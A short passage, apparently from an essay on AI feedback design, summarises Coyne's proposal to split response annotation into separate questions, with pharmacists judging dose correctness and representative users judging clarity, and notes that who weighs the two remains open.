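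The case for using experts is still strong on factual questions. A representative sample of the public has no special authority to decide whether a drug dose is safe. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own annotators and pooling method. A company could ask pharmacists whether the dose in a reply is right and weight their answers by skill. It could ask a representative sample of users whether the reply is clear and keep the full spread of their opinions.

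The company must then decide how to weigh correctness against clarity or tone when they conflict. Coyne leaves open whether designers, experts or a representative group should decide this.
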